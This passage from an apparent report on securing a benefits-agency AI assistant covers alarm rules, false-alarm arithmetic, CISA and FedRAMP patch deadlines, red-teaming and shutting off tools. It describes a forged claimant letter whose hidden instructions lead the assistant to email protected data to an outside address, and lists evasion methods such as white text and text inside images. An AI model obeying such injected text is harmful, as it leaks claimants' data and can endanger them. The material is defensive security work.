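The application can also look for unusual sequences of tool calls. On a normal request, the assistant opens one claim, searches the manual and perhaps sends one email to the address on record. Emailing any other address, sending a second email or opening a second claimant's file should trigger an alarm. For the forged letter, the strongest sign is that the recipient's address first appeared in an uploaded document. Ordinary code can check that without judging the letter's wording. False alarms will still occur, such as when a claimant writes in with a new address.

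Output scanning searches answers and emails for protected data. This assistant's legitimate output also contains protected data, so a scan for anything resembling a Social Security number would flag correct letters as well as leaks. A better check is whether an answer contains details from a claim other than the one the caseworker is working on. This would catch leaks from a search index that ignores permissions. It would miss data that an injected instruction had told the model to encode. It would also miss the forged letter, because the stolen details belonged to the claim the caseworker was working on.

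Most published measurements of detection and false-alarm rates are for classifiers that read prompts. In 2025 Meta reported that its Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in the company's own English-language tests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. Attackers who adapt to a classifier evade it much more often, as Nasr and colleagues showed with one from the same family. Few measurements have been published for canaries or tool-sequence rules in AI assistants, so an agency would have to count false alarms on its own traffic before relying on either.

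### A thousand false alarms for each attack

Even a detector that keeps its test results in real use may be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests it will catch the hostile one 99% of the time. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,999, or about 1,000. The chance that any given alarm is real is

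(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding one attack takes about 167 hours of work. Most analysts would stop looking carefully long before that.

| Hostile requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | False alarms per 100,000 requests | False alarms for each true one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
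| 99% | 1% | 1,000 | About 1,010 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 100 | About 101 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 10 | About 17 |

The last detector misses 40% of attacks, but it is probably the most useful of the three for alerting on-call staff at night, because its alarms are rare enough for a person to investigate each one.

The first detector is still worth running if responding to its alarms takes little effort. When it flags a request, the application can switch off the email tool for that request and let the caseworker send the draft herself. Even with a thousand alarms, each would take only a few seconds to handle. A larger share of alarms are also true during an attack. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, the same detector gives about ten false alarms for each true one, so a cluster of alarms about similar letters deserves more attention than a single alarm.

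### CISA's three-day deadline

When the cause of an attack is a flaw in software, US rules set a deadline for fixing it. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which federal civilian agencies have to follow. The text reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* bases each deadline on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system over a public network?
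- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The agency has to answer the first question itself, but CISA publishes answers to the last three for every flaw with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-management software, sets out the deadlines.

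| Deadline | When it applies |
| --- | --- |
| Three days, with a check for intruders | The flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
| Three days | Certain other cases, such as an exposed system where an automated attack gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an unexposed system where an automated attack gives partial control |
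| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

These are calendar days. The deadlines run from when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or when the agency finds the flaw on its own system and reports it, whichever is earlier. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. The shortest deadlines should be rare. According to Tenable, CISA found that 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

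The check for intruders exists because a patch generally does not remove an attacker who is already inside, according to CISA's announcement in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives CISA's recommended timetable, which starts when the flaw is added to the catalogue. The agency decides within two hours whether the check applies. Within the first day, it copies evidence that would disappear if a machine lost power, installs the patch and starts isolating affected systems. It spends the second day looking for stolen data and signs of the intruder's movements, and finishes a report by the end of the third.

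This fits the benefits assistant well for a flaw like the one in vLLM's media decoder, because patching the flaw would not show whether an attacker had already used it to read caseworkers' requests.

### FedRAMP's matching rules

The directive makes agencies responsible for their cloud services too. To match it, FedRAMP (2026) issued a notice on 16 June that moved the deadline for its new vulnerability rules up from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan that all agencies will be told about. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

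A provider rates the harm a flaw could do to agencies, from N0 to N5, and then reduces the risk within a set time. The table covers flaws that are likely to be exploitable and that an attacker can trigger from the internet. It combines the ratings in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) with the timeframes in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026).

| Rating | Likely effect | Class B | Class C | Class D |
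| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one agency | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency | 32 days | 16 days | 8 days |
| N2 | Narrow | 96 days | 48 days | 24 days |

These deadlines are less strict than they appear. They start when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, and a Class C provider has five days for that, so an N5 flaw could stay open for a week after its discovery. The rules also use "should" for these deadlines and "must" in other parts. A provider can also meet a deadline by lowering the flaw's rating without removing the flaw, which is sensible because disabling a vulnerable feature immediately protects agencies better than waiting a month for a perfect fix.

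### Does a prompt injection weakness count?

CISA's directive almost certainly does not cover a model's general tendency to obey hidden instructions, because the directive identifies each vulnerability by its CVE number and this tendency has none. A specific product flaw can have one, as EchoLeak did, but Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before publishing the number. According to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities with no patch.

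FedRAMP's rules are much broader. Their definition of a vulnerability covers any attribute of software, hardware or procedure that could help someone defeat the controls protecting a system, whether or not it has a CVE number. A vulnerability counts as "internet-reachable" even in a machine with no internet connection, if that machine processes hostile input from the internet. FedRAMP's example is database injection through a web application, and a claimant's letter reaches the model in much the same way. An unpatched weakness in a certified chatbot that reads outside documents and can send email seems to fit the definition, although the rules never mention prompt injection.

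If it does, the provider has to rate it, reduce the risk and report it to agencies. A weakness that the provider will not fully mitigate within 192 days becomes an "accepted vulnerability", which the provider must list and explain. Agencies would then get a written admission that the product can be misled, which certification does not otherwise give them.

A provider that sells only access to a model could avoid this by arguing that the danger comes from the email tool, which belongs to the agency's application. This argument is fair for the benefits assistant, but not for a finished chatbot with its own connections to email.

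A provider could also underrate the weakness by considering only the one woman's address that the forged letter exposed. FedRAMP counts the loss of an extremely limited amount of data as a narrow effect, or N2, which allows a Class C provider 48 days. The same trick could work on thousands of claims, so a provider should base the rating on how much data repeated attacks could expose. FedRAMP says to treat an unknown effect as debilitating until someone proves otherwise.

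The rules are weakest in how they treat filters. Once a provider filters or blocks the hostile input, FedRAMP no longer treats the vulnerability as internet-reachable, and most of the deadlines get longer. This is reasonable for database injection, where a filter can be exact. But a provider could also add a classifier and reclassify a prompt injection vulnerability as not internet-reachable, even though no fixed guardrail has held up reliably against attackers who adapt. Agencies that see this reclassification in a report should ask for the classifier's test results against adaptive attacks.

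### The FedRAMP director's warning

Some vendors told FedRAMP that they lacked the resources to fix a known, exploitable flaw exposed to the internet within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, responded at a conference on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. He said companies that approach security this way should not be selling software to anyone, and "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026) notes that he announced no new enforcement and named no provider for removal.

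The published replies were milder than the resistance he described. Nextgov's *Compliance theater is over* (2026), an opinion article, agreed with him and argued that periodic reviews cannot catch attacks at this speed. In November, Federal News Network's *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026) advised providers that good evidence about their flaws would matter more than a short list of flaws, because "evidence buys time". The sharpest criticism came before his speech, in June, when Wiley called CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", partly because a three-day deadline assumes that a patch or other mitigation already exists.

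Organizations currently take far longer than three days to fix flaws. Tenable cites a Verizon report in which organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days. Waterman still has the better argument on flaws with a known fix, especially because FedRAMP accepts partial measures in the meantime. Where no fix exists, speed matters less than whether the provider can turn off the affected feature.

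### Red-teaming before and after release

No public catalogue lists the letters that will fool the benefits assistant, so the agency has to look for them itself. Before release, a red team should attack a full copy of the assistant, using invented claimants and an email tool that delivers only to a test mailbox. The team should try white text, text inside images, other languages and fake policy notes, and rewrite any attempt that nearly works. It should record whether an email went to the wrong person, because a strange answer with no email is a smaller problem, and the answer can look normal even when a theft has occurred.

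If *n* varied letters all fail, the true rate at which attacks succeed could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so 300 failures are consistent with a 1% success rate. Showing that attacks succeed less than once in 50,000 attempts would take about 150,000 letters with no successes, and the result would apply only to the kinds of letter tested. The code that fills in the recipient's address is much easier to test because it behaves the same way every time.

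After release, the red team should occasionally add a hostile letter to a fictitious claim in the live system without warning the security staff. This tests the detectors and shows how long the staff take to respond. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures in their own detection as vulnerabilities, and an agency would do well to adopt the same rule.

Earlier test results may not hold for a new model version. FedRAMP says providers should automatically check samples of anything new or significantly changed, but does not specify testing with hostile documents. The agency should call a fixed version of the model where the provider allows it, and run the same letters through the old and new versions before switching. It needs about 760 letters for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in successful attacks from 1% to 3%. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the agency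 should start these tests when the provider announces the change. It should run the same tests for new tools and changes to the system prompt.

### Shutting off the tools

The forged letter works within seconds, so no patching deadline could protect the first victim, but a quick response can protect the next one. For example, an alarm might flag an email sent to an address that came from an uploaded letter.

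1. **Switch off the email tool.** The application should check a simple setting before every tool call, so that even a request already in progress stops at its next call. Staff on duty at night need to be able to change this setting without a software release. Telling the model to stop sending email is no substitute, because it might obey the letter instead.

2. **Revoke the credentials.** The identity service stops issuing tokens to the assistant, and the mail server rejects its existing ones. The assistant's five-minute tokens limit the damage if someone forgets this step.

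3. **Save the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, the letter and the assistant's memory. If an attacker may have taken over the inference server, they should cut off its network access but leave it running until they have copied its memory, because a restart would erase it. Switching off the email tool destroys nothing, so it can safely come first.

4. **Find the other cases.** Investigators search for the same recipient, for similar text in other letters and for other uploads by the same person. They remove hostile text from the search index and from saved memory, or the attack could start again when the tools come back on.

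5. **Warn the people affected.** The woman whose address leaked may be in danger that day, so someone should phone her before the investigation is complete. If the flaw is in a certified service, the agency should tell the provider. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) in turn makes providers inform FedRAMP and government customers about incidents that affect them or are likely to.

6. **Restore the service in stages.** Caseworkers first get a version that can read and summarize, and then one that can draft. Sending comes back only after the original letter and several variations of it have failed against the repaired system.

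A short delay on outgoing mail makes the first step more useful. If the mail server holds the assistant's messages for ten minutes, staff can delete an email flagged by an alarm before the server sends it. Few claimants would notice the wait. The agency should also practise the whole procedure, including a day when caseworkers process claims without the assistant, because staff who cannot work without it will be slow to turn it off.
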